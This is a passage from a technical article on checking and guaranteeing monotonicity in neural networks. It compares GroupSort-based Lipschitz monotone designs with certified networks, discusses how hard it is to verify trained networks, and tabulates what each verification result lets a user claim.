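As xᵢ varies with the other inputs fixed, neuron k adds a fixed amount sₖ to the slope of g when it is active and nothing when it is inactive. The limit on the norms implies |s₁| + … + |sₙ| ≤ λ. The slope of f is therefore a non-negative constant plus one non-negative term per neuron, which is |sₖ| + sₖ if the neuron is active and |sₖ| if not. Given any three points on the line, a neuron has the same state at the middle point as at one or both of the outer points, because its weighted sum is linear along the line. The slope of f at the middle point is therefore at most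 the sum of the slopes at the outer two. If f is flat at both outer points, it is flat everywhere between them, whatever the value of λ.

Nolte and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the neurons' values in small groups. Sorting passes every change on at full size, whereas an inactive ReLU blocks it. By taking minimums and maximums, a network with sorting can compute

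g(x) = max(−x/2, min(x/2, 1 − x/2)),

which has Lipschitz constant ½. Adding x/2 gives max(0, min(x, 1)), the function that no convex network could fit.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that networks with GroupSort and a slightly different rescaling can approximate every function with the given Lipschitz bound. Nolte and colleagues have no such proof for the rescaling they prefer, but they have not found a function that networks using it fail to fit.

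### What these designs cost in accuracy

Nolte and colleagues compared their design with the certified networks of Liu and colleagues on the same data:

| Data | Measure | Lipschitz design | Parameters | Certified networks | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Accuracy | 69.3% | 37 | 68.8% | 23,112 |
| Loan defaults | Accuracy | 65.4% | 753 | 65.2% | 8,502 |
| Blog comments | Error | 0.160 | 2,225 | 0.158 | 8,492 |

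On chest X-rays, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.0%. The design also did slightly better than Sivaraman and colleagues' tool COMET on heart disease and car fuel consumption, though the error ranges overlapped. Nolte and colleagues took the competing figures from the earlier papers rather than rerunning the methods, so differences of half a percentage point mean little. The results still show that a built-in guarantee need not reduce accuracy or require a large network on data of this kind.

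The LHCb particle physics experiment at CERN uses the monotone design to decide which collisions to record. In a simplified version of the task, the monotone models missed a few per cent more of the wanted particles overall than an unconstrained network did, but they kept the long-lived particles, which the unconstrained network increasingly rejected.

These designs are consistent with the hardness theorems because each network's weights provide a short proof that it is monotone. Wurm considers them a reasonable response to the hardness of checking arbitrary networks. But they require training a new network and do not help determine whether an existing one is monotone.

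### Are trained networks worst cases?

One can reply that nobody trains a network to encode a 3-SAT formula. Liu and colleagues quickly certified a network with 100 hidden neurons, which supports this reply, as does evidence that ordinary networks have far fewer activation patterns than the maximum. The competition also provides indirect evidence. For two sets of image classifiers, the benchmark organisers removed queries that a basic bound-propagation method could prove, because they were too easy. Those queries were about local robustness, however.

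Ordinary training often produces networks that are clearly not monotone, as in Sivaraman and colleagues' tests. Finding one violation in such a network is much easier than proving there are none in a network that is monotone or almost monotone.

Trained networks can also be hard to verify, even when they have few inputs. With five hours per query and the improved proof method, Marabou settled 151 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries, leaving about one in six undecided on networks with only five inputs. Soltanalian's theorem on random noise is about verifying claims about output values. It applies even to networks with one hidden layer, weights between −1 and 1 and at most three inputs to each neuron, but he does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

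No theorem identifies a property of trained networks that makes monotonicity easy to check. A developer can therefore try a verifier and rely on any sound proof it finds, but cannot know in advance that it will finish.

### What each method allows a user to claim

A monotonicity claim should specify the input, the domain and the kind of arithmetic. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, so their proofs do not rule out small drops in the output caused by rounding in the deployed program. In the table, "raising xᵢ" means raising it with all other inputs fixed.

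| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A sound verifier proves monotonicity | In exact arithmetic, raising xᵢ never lowers the output anywhere in this box, provided the verifier has no bugs. |
| An independent checker accepts the proof | The same claim, provided the checker is correct and the formula states the right property. |
| Any tool finds a violation | The network is not monotone in xᵢ, as these two inputs show. |
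| A sound verifier stops with a slope bound of −s | Raising xᵢ by r lowers the output by at most s·r in this box. |
| A verifier returns "unknown" or runs out of time, with no bound | No claim about monotonicity. |
| N independent random pairs all pass | With 95% confidence, a pair drawn in the same way violates monotonicity with probability at most 3/N. |
| A grid with spacing h passes, and L is a valid ∞-norm bound | Raising xᵢ never lowers the output by more than L·h in this box. |
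| A sound verifier proves monotonicity with the other features fixed | For people with these values of the other features, raising xᵢ never lowers the output. |
| COMET repairs each prediction | Raising xᵢ never lowers the repaired prediction, though it may lower the original network's output. |
| The weights satisfy a monotone design's constraints | In exact arithmetic, raising xᵢ never lowers the output for any input. |
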